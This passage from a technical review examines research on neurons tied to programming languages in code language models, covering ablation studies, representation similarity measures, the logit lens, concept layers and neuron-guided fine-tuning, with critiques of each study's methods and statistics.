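| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, none | 79.3% | 76.8% | 76.8% | 71.3% | 98.2% |
| Qwen, universal set (27,086) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
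| Qwen, random set (27,086) | 25.6% | 28.0% | 30.5% | 22.0% | 50.0% |

The universal set makes up 0.9% of the units counted in Llama and 0.6% in Qwen. Removing random sets of the same size cut pass@3 by 49% to 77%, which suggests that much of the damage comes from the number of units removed. In Llama, removing the random set left an average score of only 15%. Since a score can't fall below zero, this test can't show how much more the model depends on the universal set than on a random one.

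LAPE also produced a universal set of 14,304 units for Llama, and removing it reduced every score to zero as well. LAPE thus found units that are essential to Llama overall, although it did badly at finding units that are essential for a single language.

### What a score of zero can mean

Yin and colleagues conclude that the set has a "foundational role in encoding universal programming constructs". It might contain neurons that handle loops or nested brackets in any language. But removing neurons that the model needs to process any text, or to read the problems' English descriptions of each function, would give the same result. Yin and colleagues tested the models only on code.

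A model can fail every programming problem without losing anything specific to programming. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest set of units whose removal makes a model collapse. They added noise to a 30-token passage from Wikipedia, ranked units by how much their activations changed, and zeroed them from the top until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. In Llama 3.3 70B, this took only seven units. The model's HumanEval score fell from 29.9% to zero, and its scores on six other benchmarks also fell to zero. One of these was a four-choice science test on which guessing would score about 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers of any kind.

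Llama 3 8B, which has almost the same architecture as the model Yin and colleagues used, collapsed after losing five units. A random 0.9% of a model's units has less than one chance in ten billion of including five particular ones, but a set chosen for high activation in every language could easily include them all. Leaving even one of these units in place can make a large difference. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing four critical units raised perplexity from 18 to 1.6 million, while removing any three of them raised it to 25 at most.

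This could explain why the universal sets did more damage than the random ones. However, when Qin and colleagues ranked units by activation or gradient size in three models of about 70 billion parameters, removing the top 1,000 raised perplexity only modestly. The universal set in Llama is twelve times as large, and PLS combines both quantities, so the set may or may not include the critical units.

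Very active units can also matter because they supply a constant that the rest of the model depends on. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found a few entries of the residual stream with enormous values that hardly changed with the input. In Llama 2 7B, the largest was about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. Setting four of these entries to zero made perplexity too large for the computer to represent and cut average accuracy on five tests from 69% to 37%, while setting them to their average values changed almost nothing.

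*House of Cards* (2024), which mainly studies Llama 3 8B, traces massive activations to the hidden units of a feed-forward block. A search among feed-forward neurons could therefore pick up their source. How much this matters depends on the model. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that zeroing massive activations severely damaged some models, including Llama 2 7B, but did little or no damage to others.

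Research on natural languages has the same problem of interpretation. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, looked for units whose removal noticeably changed the model's output for every input in a language. They called a unit shared if it met this test in all six languages they studied. In recent models such as Qwen2.5, removing the shared units often raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude more than removing the units tied to particular languages, while removing random units had little effect. The researchers take this result as a sign of abstract thought that is independent of language. But their definition counts any unit the model needs for all text as shared, whether or not it has anything to do with thought.

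### A test that would separate the two readings

The missing test is to remove the universal set and measure the loss on English and Chinese articles as well as on code. The loss should rise much more on code if the set holds shared programming knowledge, and sharply on everything if the model needs the set for any text. Loss is a better measure here than pass@3, which can't fall below zero. Removing the units in small steps would also help, because a completely collapsed model fails at everything.

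The test should also replace activations with their averages instead of zero, using separate averages for the positions where massive values appear. In Llama 2 7B, they appear only on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. The test should also include a programming language that wasn't used to select the units, such as Ruby. Removing units that serve programming in general should also worsen the model's performance on Ruby.

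Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, made a similar comparison, but with neurons chosen to separate code from other text. They divided each neuron's average absolute activation on code by its average on general text, then removed the neurons with the highest ratios, 2% at a time. In OPT 6.7B, an older Meta model, removing enough neurons to reduce next-token accuracy on code by about 80% reduced it by about 20% on general text. Some neurons evidently matter much more for code than for general text. This doesn't show whether the universal set consists of such neurons, because a neuron that is highly active on everything has a ratio near 1.

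Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used a method that would deal with the constants automatically. They wrote pairs of problems that differ slightly but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron, they multiplied the difference in activation between the two problems by a gradient that measures the neuron's effect on the answer. A neuron with the same activation on both problems scores zero, however active it is.

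They applied this to 46 tasks in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they took the top 0.1% of neurons and replaced their activations with those from the other problem in the pair. This lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The domains were language, physical reasoning, social reasoning and formal reasoning, which included code, arithmetic and logic. The programs were in Python, so the study can't identify neurons that serve several programming languages. Testing pairs of programs in all five languages alongside pairs of English sentences could identify them.

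### Code as one domain among four

In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee compared code with English, Spanish and Chinese. They studied instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, which have 939,008 feed-forward neurons between them. For each neuron n and domain d, they computed M(d, n), the average absolute value of the neuron's activation. Here the activation is the full product of the gate and the linear input. The neuron's share for domain d is

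share(d, n) = M(d, n) / (M(1, n) + … + M(K, n))

where K is the number of domains. With four domains, a neuron that is equally active in all of them has a share of 0.25 in each. A share of 0.60 means that the neuron is 4.5 times as active in one domain as it is, on average, in the other three.

They excluded the 0.1% of neurons with the highest average activation across the domains, which is about 459 neurons in Mistral. They reasoned that removing such neurons harms every domain, which would inflate the apparent damage from removing any set that contained them. They cite Sun and colleagues for this, although that study concerned the residual stream. The precaution is sensible, but Yin and colleagues describe nothing similar. If removing very active neurons causes a general collapse, one would expect to find those neurons in the universal set.

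In Qwen, 1.14% of the remaining neurons had a share above 60% for some domain, compared with 0.65% in Llama and 0.84% in Mistral. To test what such neurons do, Armstrong and colleagues zeroed the 2% of neurons with the highest share for each of the four domains. These sets together contain about 8% of a model's neurons, so at most one in seven of the zeroed neurons had a share above 60%.

They then measured how much removing each set raised the loss in each domain, beyond the effect of removing an equal number of random neurons. On average, the loss in the target domain rose by 1.82 nats per token in Qwen, 2.19 in Llama and 3.37 in Mistral. In the other domains, the average change was between −0.06 and +0.01. The largest effect was in Mistral, where removing the Chinese neurons raised the loss by 8.58 nats on Chinese and 0.013 on English. The paper also reports ratios of the change in the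 target domain to the change in other domains, as high as 595 to 1, but these mean little because the change in other domains is close to zero and sometimes negative.

The separation between code and natural language is convincing, but all the code came from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. A neuron with a high share for code could respond to any programming language or only to Python, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

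### Mathematics and the code neurons

Armstrong and colleagues also gave the models 150 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions written in English. The table shows the percentage each model solved.

| Neurons removed | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 37.3% | 40.7% |
| Random | 36.0% | 29.3% | 34.0% |
| Code | 18.7% | 5.3% | 18.0% |
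| English | 37.3% | 16.0% | 32.0% |
| Spanish | 32.0% | 29.3% | 30.7% |
| Chinese | 34.7% | 19.3% | 34.7% |

Scores were 16 to 24 points lower after removing the code neurons than after removing random ones. With 150 problems, a difference of about 10 points is significant at the 5% level, so all three results are unlikely to be chance. However, the random neurons were drawn only once, and Qwen scored higher without them than it did intact. Removing the code neurons lowered Qwen's score by 12 points compared with the intact model.

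The paper concludes that mathematical reasoning relies on the code neurons rather than the English ones. The Qwen and Mistral results fit this conclusion, but removing the English neurons lowered Llama's score by 13 points, which is also a significant drop.

The link between code and mathematics may come from surface features, since Python and worked solutions to mathematics problems both contain more digits, operators and line breaks than prose does. But Han and colleagues also found that code and mathematics share neurons, and some of their arithmetic problems spelled out the numbers in words, so some of the overlap probably comes from the calculation itself. Either way, neurons that respond more to code than to prose are not necessarily used only for code.

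### Academic subjects and the role of training data

Armstrong and colleagues repeated the analysis with four groups of academic subjects: quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. No neuron in any model had a share above 60%, and 99% of neurons had a share below about 39%. Yet a simple linear classifier could identify the subject of a question from the model's internal state with more than 85% accuracy. This is possible because a classifier can add up slight preferences across thousands of neurons.

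The paper describes the damage from removing each subject's neurons as flat, although the average harm to the target subject was up to 2.4 times the harm to the others. The sets for different subjects barely overlapped, as was also true of the sets for different languages. Small overlaps are therefore poor evidence of specialisation. They are expected when each neuron's shares must add up to 1 and each set includes only the top 2%.

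Armstrong and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training data. Chinese text and Python code consist largely of different tokens, so training on one mostly leaves the neurons used for the other alone. Questions about biology and physics share most of their vocabulary and grammar, so training on both adjusts the same neurons. This is plausible, but they didn't train any models to test it. Their supporting evidence from mathematics is weak. They say that removing the Chinese neurons has a larger effect in models that presumably saw more Chinese mathematics in training. But the effect was much larger in Llama than in Qwen, which one would expect to have seen the most because it comes from Alibaba, a Chinese company.

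If the explanation is right, Java and C# should have few neurons of their own, because they share most of their keywords and punctuation. The ablations by Kargaran and colleagues partly support this. The effects were weak for Java and C# and strongest for Go and PHP, which have distinctive tokens such as Go's `:=` and the `$` before every PHP variable. Pochinkov and Schoots likewise found it harder to separate Python from other code than to separate code from general text. But removing the Java set hurt JavaScript and C++ more than C#, which is not what we would expect if Java and C# rely on the same neurons.

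The 60% threshold would also miss neurons that respond only to Java and C#, because a neuron equally active on both and inactive on everything else has a share of 50% in each. Training two small models on the same Java and C# files, one with ordinary tokens and one with a separate copy of every token for each language, would test the effect of token overlap directly. If Java-specific neurons appeared only in the second model, token overlap would be the likely reason for their absence from the first.

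### Neurons that recur across models

"Universal" can also describe a neuron that recurs in separately trained models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of GPT-2 trained from different random starting weights. For each neuron in one version, they found the neuron in each of the others whose activations correlated with it most closely over 100 million tokens. They called the neuron universal if these correlations were, on average, more than 0.5 higher than the best correlations with random mixtures of neurons. By this measure, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium were universal, as were about 4% of those in GPT-2 Small.

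Neurons that recur across models are often the opposite of neurons that serve every programming language. They are usually inactive but occasionally very active, and many respond to a single word, a letter or a topic such as medicine. Most of the neurons that fired most often did not recur across models. A neuron that responds only to `func` in Go could recur in every model and still be exclusive to one language.

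Neurons that recur across versions of a model can also be important to it. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) zeroed the roughly 5% of neurons that recurred across versions of GPT-2 Small. This changed the model's predictions far more than zeroing the other 95% or so, and the effect was largest in the first layer. A neuron whose zeroing severely damages a model may therefore respond to very little or be active on almost everything.

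## Sharing between related languages, and where in the network it occurs

Some neurons may serve a few related languages, such as C++ and Java, but not every language. One way to look for such sharing is to switch off one language's neurons and check which other languages the model then handles worse. Another is to compare the vectors a model computes for the same program written in different languages. The two methods group the languages in ways that only partly match.

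### Damage to other languages

Yin and colleagues tested each of their PLS sets on all five languages. For the most informative pairs, the table shows the change in pass@3 relative to the intact model and the effect of removing the same number of random units.

| Units removed | Language tested | Llama, PLS | Llama, random | Qwen, PLS | Qwen, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | Java | −35.8% | −14.8% | −23.8% | −0.8% |
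| C++ | Go | −28.1% | −29.8% | −17.1% | −0.9% |
| C++ | JavaScript | −23.9% | −38.8% | −13.0% | −0.6% |
| Java | C++ | −9.0% | −24.3% | −6.2% | +0.8% |
| Java | JavaScript | +11.9% | −10.4% | 0.0% | −0.6% |
| Python | JavaScript | −77.6% | −8.9% | −1.2% | −16.1% |
| Python | C++ | −38.5% | −23.1% | −5.4% | −19.2% |
| Python | Java | −25.9% | −18.5% | −20.9% | −22.2% |

They write that the damage often corresponds to "phylogenetic relationships", meaning the family tree of programming languages. Their main example is C++ and Java, which share C-style syntax. After the C++ units were removed, Llama solved 29 fewer Java problems and Qwen 30 fewer, compared with 12 and 1 fewer after random units were removed.

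Removing the Java units hardly affected C++. Llama solved 7 fewer C++ problems and Qwen 8 fewer, which could be chance, and in Llama removing a random set did more harm. A family relationship is mutual, so it can't explain this asymmetry. Set size may explain some of it in Llama, where the C++ set is more than twice as large as the Java set, but Qwen's two sets are almost the same size.

A likelier explanation is that PLS assigns each unit to at most one language. If scores for C++ are higher, units shared by C++ and Java will be assigned to C++, and the Java set will keep only units that matter far more to Java. The rule also excludes units that matter equally to two related languages and little to any others, though these units would be the best evidence for a family tree of languages.

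Language relatedness is less able to explain the results for Python and JavaScript. Removing Llama's Python units eliminated 52 of its 67 JavaScript solutions, while removing Qwen's eliminated 2 of 161, although Qwen's Python set was twice as large. The link in Llama is probably real, since removing the Python neurons that LAPE selected also hurt JavaScript more than any other language. But how closely two languages are related doesn't depend on the model, so it can't explain why Llama and Qwen differ. Yin and colleagues suggest that architecture or training data may be responsible.

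It is also unclear why Python should be JavaScript's closest relative. Yin and colleagues group the two as dynamically typed scripting languages, but JavaScript's braces and `for` loops resemble those of Java and C++. Languages can be related by syntax, typing or purpose, so almost any pattern of damage would fit one of these relationships.

The perplexity results of Kargaran and colleagues give better support for sharing between related languages. In Llama 3.1, removing the C neurons hurt C++ more than any other non-target language, and removing the C++ neurons did the same to C. Python and Ruby formed another such pair, as did Go and Rust. Mutual damage is easier to find with LAPE because it can assign the same neuron to both languages, and the C and C++ result may also partly reflect mislabeled header files. Still, these pairs are mostly the ones a programmer would expect, and Yin and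 colleagues could not have found any of them with the five languages they tested.

*The Rise and Down of Babel Tower* (2024) offers one possible explanation for why models might differ. In this study, a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose only programming language was Python received further training on PHP, C#, Go or C++. Performance in PHP and C# rose, then gradually declined, then settled. The study also tracked how many correct answers depended on knowledge from the Python data. The paper hypothesizes that a model first processes a new language through a knowledge system dominated by its primary language, and later develops a separate system for each language.

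On this account, JavaScript might still depend on Python in Llama but no longer in Qwen. The amount of training code alone doesn't make this likely, since Llama 3.1 was trained on about 2.5 trillion tokens of code and Qwen2.5-Coder on a little over 3 trillion. Model size or the mix of languages could matter more. Testing Python and JavaScript at successive stages of one model's training would show whether the dependence fades.

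### MEXA and the best-aligned languages

Kargaran and colleagues also measured sharing without removing any neurons. They took 581 code snippets from the programming website GeeksforGeeks, each written in C, C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP and Python. For every layer, they computed one vector per snippet and checked whether translations of the same snippet had similar vectors.

The vector is a weighted average over the snippet's T tokens. If hₜ is the model's internal vector at token t, then

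e = Σ wₜhₜ, wₜ = t / (1 + 2 + … + T)

Later tokens are weighted more heavily because each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so later vectors contain more context. Cosine similarity then compares two snippets by the angle between their vectors. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Raw cosines can mislead, because a model may give high values to unrelated texts as well. Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*, found this problem in natural languages. Across 116 languages, the average cosine between English sentences and their translations in Llama 1 7B had a correlation of 0.91 with the average for mismatched sentences. Their score, also called MEXA, therefore uses only comparisons between cosines. Let cᵢⱼ be the cosine between text i in one language and text j in the other:

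MEXA = share of texts i for which cᵢᵢ is greater than cᵢⱼ and cⱼᵢ for every j ≠ i

A translated pair counts if its cosine is higher than that of every mismatched alternative. A margin of 0.01 is enough, whether the pair's cosine is 0.95 or 0.60. In a random table of similarities for 581 snippets, each pair would have about a 0.1% chance of counting, so a high score is very unlikely to be due to chance.

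C# had the highest alignment with the other languages in both CodeLlama and Llama 3.1, only slightly ahead of Java, C and C++. Python had the lowest, and its best match was JavaScript. Kargaran and colleagues connect this to their ablations, where C# and Java, the best-aligned languages in Llama 3.1, were also among the hardest to isolate, as one would expect if they shared many neurons with other languages.

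The connection between alignment and the rise in perplexity is only rough. C was almost as well aligned as C#, but losing its own neurons raised its perplexity more than twice as much. Python was the least aligned, but its perplexity rose no more than C's. Seven languages are also too few to establish a general relationship.

Much of the alignment may come from the snippets' shared text, since translations on GeeksforGeeks use the same variable names and mostly the same comments. A model could match a C# snippet to its Java version by recognising an unusual name, without representing what either does. Running MEXA again with different variable names in each translation and no comments would show how much alignment remains.

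### What the logit lens shows

The logit lens shows which words a model's intermediate vectors are closest to. Normally, the model multiplies only its final vector by a matrix that gives every possible next token a score. The logit lens applies the same step early, to the vector h after layer ℓ:

scores at layer ℓ = LayerNorm(h) · W_U

LayerNorm rescales the vector, and W_U is the matrix. Converting the scores to probabilities shows what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

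Kargaran and colleagues applied this method while the models translated code between the seven languages in all 42 directions. They used an English dictionary and keyword lists for 22 programming languages to classify the ten most likely tokens at each layer. No group had a noticeable probability in the first half of the network. From about layer 15, English words and programming keywords became more likely than the correct token, then declined as the correct token overtook them. In one translation of a Java loop into Rust, CodeLlama's intermediate layers gave `range`, `until` and `interval` where the Rust code only required `..`.

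English words had the highest probability overall. Among individual programming languages, the output language ranked first, followed by C++ and C#, and the input language was less prominent. Kargaran and colleagues conclude that the models' internal concepts are closest to English and to languages such as C++ and C#.

The word lists weaken the second part of this conclusion. C++ and C# have some of the longest keyword lists, so a token has more chances to match them. Words such as `for` and `while` also appear in many lists, including the English one. Comparing lists of equal length, or counting only keywords unique to one language, would be a fairer test of whether C++ and C# are special. The detour doesn't depend on how one assigns words to languages, because the intermediate words in the Rust example belong to neither Java nor Rust.

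### Similarity after correcting for shared direction and length

Yun, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Language Boundaries*, compared 19 programming languages and found that Go was the centre of a model's representation of code, the language to which the others lie closest. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, argue that similarity measures had not adequately controlled for two distortions.

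One distortion is that a model's vectors tend to point in roughly the same direction, whatever the text. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, even though they share only their large first component. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. Diera and colleagues measured this effect on randomly paired programs. Even in the layer where it was weakest, the average cosine was 0.74 in CodeLlama 7B, 0.84 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 0.94 in StarEncoder, a much smaller model.

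Pairs of languages with very different program lengths also tended to have lower similarity. In the study's collection of solutions to competition problems, the average Python program had 279 characters and the average Rust program had 1,705. Program length was more strongly correlated with the similarity between code and English problem descriptions, reaching an absolute value of 0.96 in Qwen.

Diera and colleagues found groups of languages but no common centre after they subtracted the average vector and kept only programs of 200 to 800 characters. Python and Ruby were close in all three models. C and C++ were close in StarEncoder and Qwen, but less so in CodeLlama. In the LAPE ablations, these were two of the pairs where ablating one language's neurons most damaged performance on the other, so both kinds of evidence show some family structure.

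They also tested whether any language works well as an intermediary. For each pair of languages, they rotated the vectors of both into the space of a third, then checked how high the solution to the same problem ranked among 100 candidates. They ranked the nine intermediaries for each pair from 1 (best) to 9, so an average one would have a mean rank of 5. PHP had the best mean rank at 4.36, closely followed by C++ and JavaScript, while C# had 5.08 and Python 5.90. However, the best intermediary changed with the settings of the analysis. Ruby and Python were consistently the best for matching English descriptions to code. The rotation imposes the intermediary, so these results don't show that a model translates through any of these languages.

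### What this changes in the earlier account

The ablation results don't use cosines, so these distortions don't affect them. Diera and colleagues include MEXA among the vulnerable measures, but its score compares cosines with one another, and a shared direction that raises them all by a similar amount will rarely change which is highest. However, if a few vectors lie close to all the others, their cosines will be higher than those of some correct translations, which will lower the score.

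Program length could still affect alignment. A long Java program usually has a long C# translation, so if vectors partly reflect length, programs will be easier to match with their translations. This would help languages of similar verbosity most and would tend to disadvantage Python, whose programs were the shortest in Diera and colleagues' collection. The high alignment of C# and Java therefore shows that their translations are easy to match, but it is poor evidence that either language is a centre.

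Diera and colleagues didn't recompute MEXA with their controls, but they ran a similar test that matched solutions directly. Match quality varied widely between language pairs, and again no language was central. The programs were competition submissions, which didn't necessarily share names or comments, so this test avoids a major weakness of the GeeksforGeeks data.

The claim that the models' concepts lie near English holds up better, because it rests on the logit lens and not on similarity between programs. But Ruby, Kotlin, Python and JavaScript were closest to the English problem descriptions, while Java, C, C++ and Go were farthest. Shared vocabulary doesn't explain this, since Java shared the most words with the descriptions.

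### Drift towards Python

A language can appear often in a model's output without being central to how the model represents code. Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2025), in *Programming Language Confusion*, asked ten models to solve short problems in 13 languages and checked which language the models used. The share of answers in the requested language ranged from 74% for StarCoder2 to 98% for Qwen2.5, with Llama 3.1 8B at 77%.

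When models wrote code in the wrong language, that language was most often Python in five of the ten models, Java in four and JavaScript in one, so the study's description of Python as a "universal attractor" is too strong. Models also confused related languages, writing Java instead of C# or C++, and JavaScript instead of PHP or TypeScript. In a separate set of problems whose prompts named the language, eight of the ten models used the right one at least 98.9% of the time. Most of the confusion therefore seems to come from prompts that don't specify the language strongly enough, rather than from an inability to keep languages apart.

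Other work finds that models prefer Python when they are free to choose the language. Twist, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Study of LLMs’ Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, report that eight models chose Python in 58% of high-performance projects for which it was not the best language. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* found similar behavior within a task in more recent coding agents, which avoid unfamiliar languages by writing a prototype in Python.

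Diera and colleagues suggest that Python is prominent because it is close to English, the language of most instructions. This would explain why models use Python so often even though it is a poor intermediary between other languages. The amount of Python in training data could also explain this, and the two causes are hard to separate.

Drift may also account for some of the off-target damage, if a model without its C++ units starts to write another language when asked for Java. Running a language detector on the failed programs, like the one Moumoula and colleagues used, would show how often this happens.

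Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, also searched five base models for small groups of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks that produce the Python preference, with Rust, C# and PHP as the alternatives. They copied each group's activations from a prompt in the other language into a Python prompt, then measured how far the prediction shifted compared with random groups of the same size. When the search could keep 12 components, one of the 15 groups passed the test. With 40 components, six passed. Only one combination of model and language passed at both limits.

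At this coarser level, Kumar and colleagues found no consistent place in the models where the preference for Python arises. The successful groups lay at very different depths and had no common structure. The size of the preference also depended heavily on the prompts, with a measured gap of about 1.6 out of a possible 2 on prompts built to force a choice of language and about 0.01 on ordinary code.

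### The concept layers

Yin and colleagues asked where a model represents what a program does, separately from how it is written. They identified "concept layers" in the middle of the network, at layers 8 to 15 of 32 in Llama and 31 to 43 of 64 in Qwen.

Two experiments measured the similarity between programs at each layer. The first compared a function with a copy whose variable names had been replaced with random strings, using the copy only if it still passed the function's tests. The second compared solutions to the same problem in different languages. Both experiments averaged each program's token vectors at each layer and computed the cosine between the two averages. Similarity was at or near its highest in the concept layers.

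They also trained a simple classifier to predict each token's role in the program's syntax tree, a diagram of how the parts of the code fit together. A token might belong to a loop or a function definition. Accuracy was highest in the early layers, fell to its lowest at layer 9 in Llama and layer 36 in Qwen, then recovered. Yin and colleagues interpret high similarity combined with low accuracy as a sign of an abstract representation of the program's logic.

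The similarity tests use raw cosines and include no pairs of unrelated programs, a weakness that Diera and colleagues describe. A cosine of 0.9 at some layer means little if unrelated programs also score 0.9 there. This weakness may not explain the peak itself, though, because in CodeLlama unrelated programs were least similar around the middle layers. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for Llama 3.1 8B.

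Clone detection, the task of deciding whether two differently written pieces of code do the same thing, provides the missing comparison. A layer in which all programs look alike would do badly at it. Yin and colleagues classified a pair as clones if its cosine similarity exceeded a threshold they had set on separate data. The F1 score peaked at 0.823 in layer 9 of Llama and at about 0.86 in layer 38 of Qwen, both within the concept layers. Asking the models directly whether two pieces of code were equivalent gave 0.684 and 0.768. The middle layers' advantage over other layers is better evidence than their advantage over direct questions, which are a weak baseline for base models.

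Diera and colleagues found further support by comparing solutions to the same problem with solutions to different problems. The contrast was strongest in the intermediate to late layers. A classifier for the type of problem also worked best at about 50% to 60% of the depth in CodeLlama and the smaller Qwen model. This matches the depth of the larger Qwen model's concept layers, but Llama's concept layers come earlier, between a quarter and half of the way through.

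The middle layers make equivalent programs easier to match, but they still encode which language each program is in. Another classifier trained by Diera and colleagues identified the programming language almost perfectly at nearly every depth, so "language-agnostic", the term Yin and colleagues use for these layers, is too strong.

### Fitting the layers together

For Llama 3.1 8B, the results from firing rates, the logit lens and the concept layers fit into one sequence.

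| Layers | Observation |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | most of the neurons that LAPE selects |
| 8–15 | high similarity between equivalent programs, least accurate syntax probe, best clone detection |
| from about 15 | English words and keywords become likely under the logit lens |
| 18–22 | a second group of neurons that LAPE selects |
| 29–31 | most of the neurons exclusive to one programming language |

The concept layers lie between the two groups of LAPE neurons. This fits the idea that early layers process the surface of the code and late layers process its output syntax, and it suggests that the layers between them process what the program does. The middle layers can have few selective neurons while the language remains easy to identify, because what the early layers add to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The middle layers therefore don't need to compute the language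 again.

MEXA's results fit this sequence less well. Its scores for code kept rising almost to the end of the network, reaching about 0.9 on average in the second-to-last layer, whereas the similarity that Yin and colleagues measured gradually declined after the middle. The two measures can move in opposite directions because MEXA compares the similarity of equivalent programs with that of unrelated ones. If equivalent programs have a cosine of 0.95 and unrelated ones range up to 0.96, similarity is high, but some programs are closer to an unrelated program than to their own translation. If the values later fall to 0.80 and 0.60, similarity is lower, but every program is closest to its translation.

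This doesn't explain why clone detection, which also depends on telling equivalent programs from unrelated ones, got worse in the upper layers. The difference may come from the shared variable names in the MEXA data. Late layers are used to predict the next token, and two translations with the same names and comments often have the same next token, even when their syntax differs. In natural languages, where translations share few words, Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues found that vectors were most language-neutral in the middle layers and became language-specific again at the end.

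## Changing a model through its language neurons: fine-tuning and steering

If a small set of neurons handles Go, changing those neurons should be an efficient way to change how a model writes Go. Researchers have tried training selected neurons further and steering, which means altering a model's internal state while it runs. Neither approach has yet shown that changing single neurons is a good way to control how a model writes a programming language. Steering with a vector that spreads over many neurons has worked in more models.

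### Training only the selected neurons

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples. Updating every weight takes a lot of memory and can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the model gets worse at things it could do before. A common cheaper method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves each original weight matrix W alone and trains a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

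If W has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 14,336 columns. With r = 16, LoRA trains 294,912 weights instead of 58.7 million. The product BA has the same shape as W, so LoRA can still change every neuron in the layer.

In their neuron-guided fine-tuning, Yin and colleagues instead trained only weights linked to the units that PLS selected for the target language. They tuned Llama 3.1 8B on one language at a time, using the multilingual benchmark McEval for both training and testing. The table gives some of the pass@3 scores.

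| Language used for tuning | Language tested | Before tuning | LoRA | Neuron-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Python | 36% | 42% | 46% |
| C++ | C++ | 48% | 48% | 50% |
| JavaScript | JavaScript | 38% | 52% | 44% |
| Python | Go | 48% | 34% | 38% |
| JavaScript | Go | 48% | 42% | 40% |
| JavaScript | Python | 36% | 32% | 38% |

Across the five tunings, scores in the other languages fell by an average of 2.6% with the neuron-guided method and 7.0% with LoRA. Yin and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms LoRA, updates fewer weights, and greatly reduces forgetting.

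The test is too small to support this. Every score is an even percentage, which suggests 50 problems per language. If so, the advantage in Python is 23 problems against 21, and LoRA's advantage in JavaScript is 26 against 22. By the formula used earlier for HumanEval-X, a score near 50% on 50 problems has a standard error of about 7 points. Two scores would have to differ by about 20 points to be significant, or perhaps 15 if compared problem by problem. All the differences between the two methods in the table are well below that.

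The averages for forgetting are relative falls, so the falls in percentage points are smaller. Llama's scores before tuning average 45%, which makes the falls about 1.2 and 3.2 points, a difference of roughly one problem per language. Each average covers 20 combinations of tuned and tested language. Even if these were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 2 points, as large as the difference. The widest gap came after tuning on C++, where scores in the other languages fell by 16.4% with LoRA and 5.4% with the neuron-guided method. This gap is about ten problems out of 200, from a single training run of each method.

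The neuron-guided method may also have caused less forgetting because it updated fewer weights. LoRA updated 0.53% of the model's weights in every case, while the neuron-guided method updated 0.12% for JavaScript and 0.10% for Java. A smaller update leaves more of the old behavior in place, whichever neurons it changes, and in JavaScript it also brought a smaller gain. Python is the fairer comparison because the neuron-guided method updated 0.48% of the weights, close to LoRA's 0.53%. The model solved 24 Go problems before the Python training, 5 fewer after the neuron-guided method, and 7 fewer after LoRA. Yin and colleagues did not train an equal number of randomly chosen units, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the choice of units mattered.

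It is also unclear which weights they trained. They describe unfreezing whole modules that contain selected units, such as the gate matrix of a layer. But one gate matrix makes up 0.73% of Llama 3.1 8B, which is more than they report training for any of these three languages. The reported shares match about 8,192 trained weights per selected unit, or two vectors of 4,096. So they probably trained only the weights attached to each selected unit, which is closer to neuron-level tuning than the method they describe.

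### What natural languages add

Mondal and colleagues asked whether language neurons could help a model carry a skill from one natural language to another. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B on English examples of a task, then tested them on the same task in languages for which they had given no examples. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the other was to answer questions about a passage.

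Overwriting the target language's neurons during the test helped little and sometimes greatly reduced performance. Setting the neurons that LAPE selected in Llama to their average activations for the target language changed accuracy on the sentence task from 70.0% to 70.4% in Urdu and from 80.5% to 79.5% in Vietnamese. On the question task, the same edit cut the share of exactly correct Chinese answers from 56% to 10%. Mondal and colleagues suggest that these neurons also carry information needed for the task, and that replacing their activations with an average erases it.

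Training the neurons didn't help either. Mondal and colleagues multiplied the LoRA correction by a mask M of ones and zeros, so that only selected neurons could change:

W′ = W + M ⊗ (BA)

Tuning the English neurons gave 80.2% accuracy in Vietnamese and tuning the Vietnamese neurons gave 80.1%, compared with 80.5% for the ordinary zero-shot model. Tuning randomly chosen neurons gave similar results.

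This is weaker evidence against language neurons than it seems, because Mondal and colleagues also trained the attention layers and the final classifier in every version. Those parts may have learned the task by themselves, so that the choice of neurons made no difference. The training text was also in English. LAPE selects Vietnamese neurons partly because they rarely fire on other languages, and a neuron whose activation is near zero receives almost no gradient for its output weights. Training on English could therefore change the Vietnamese neurons very little.

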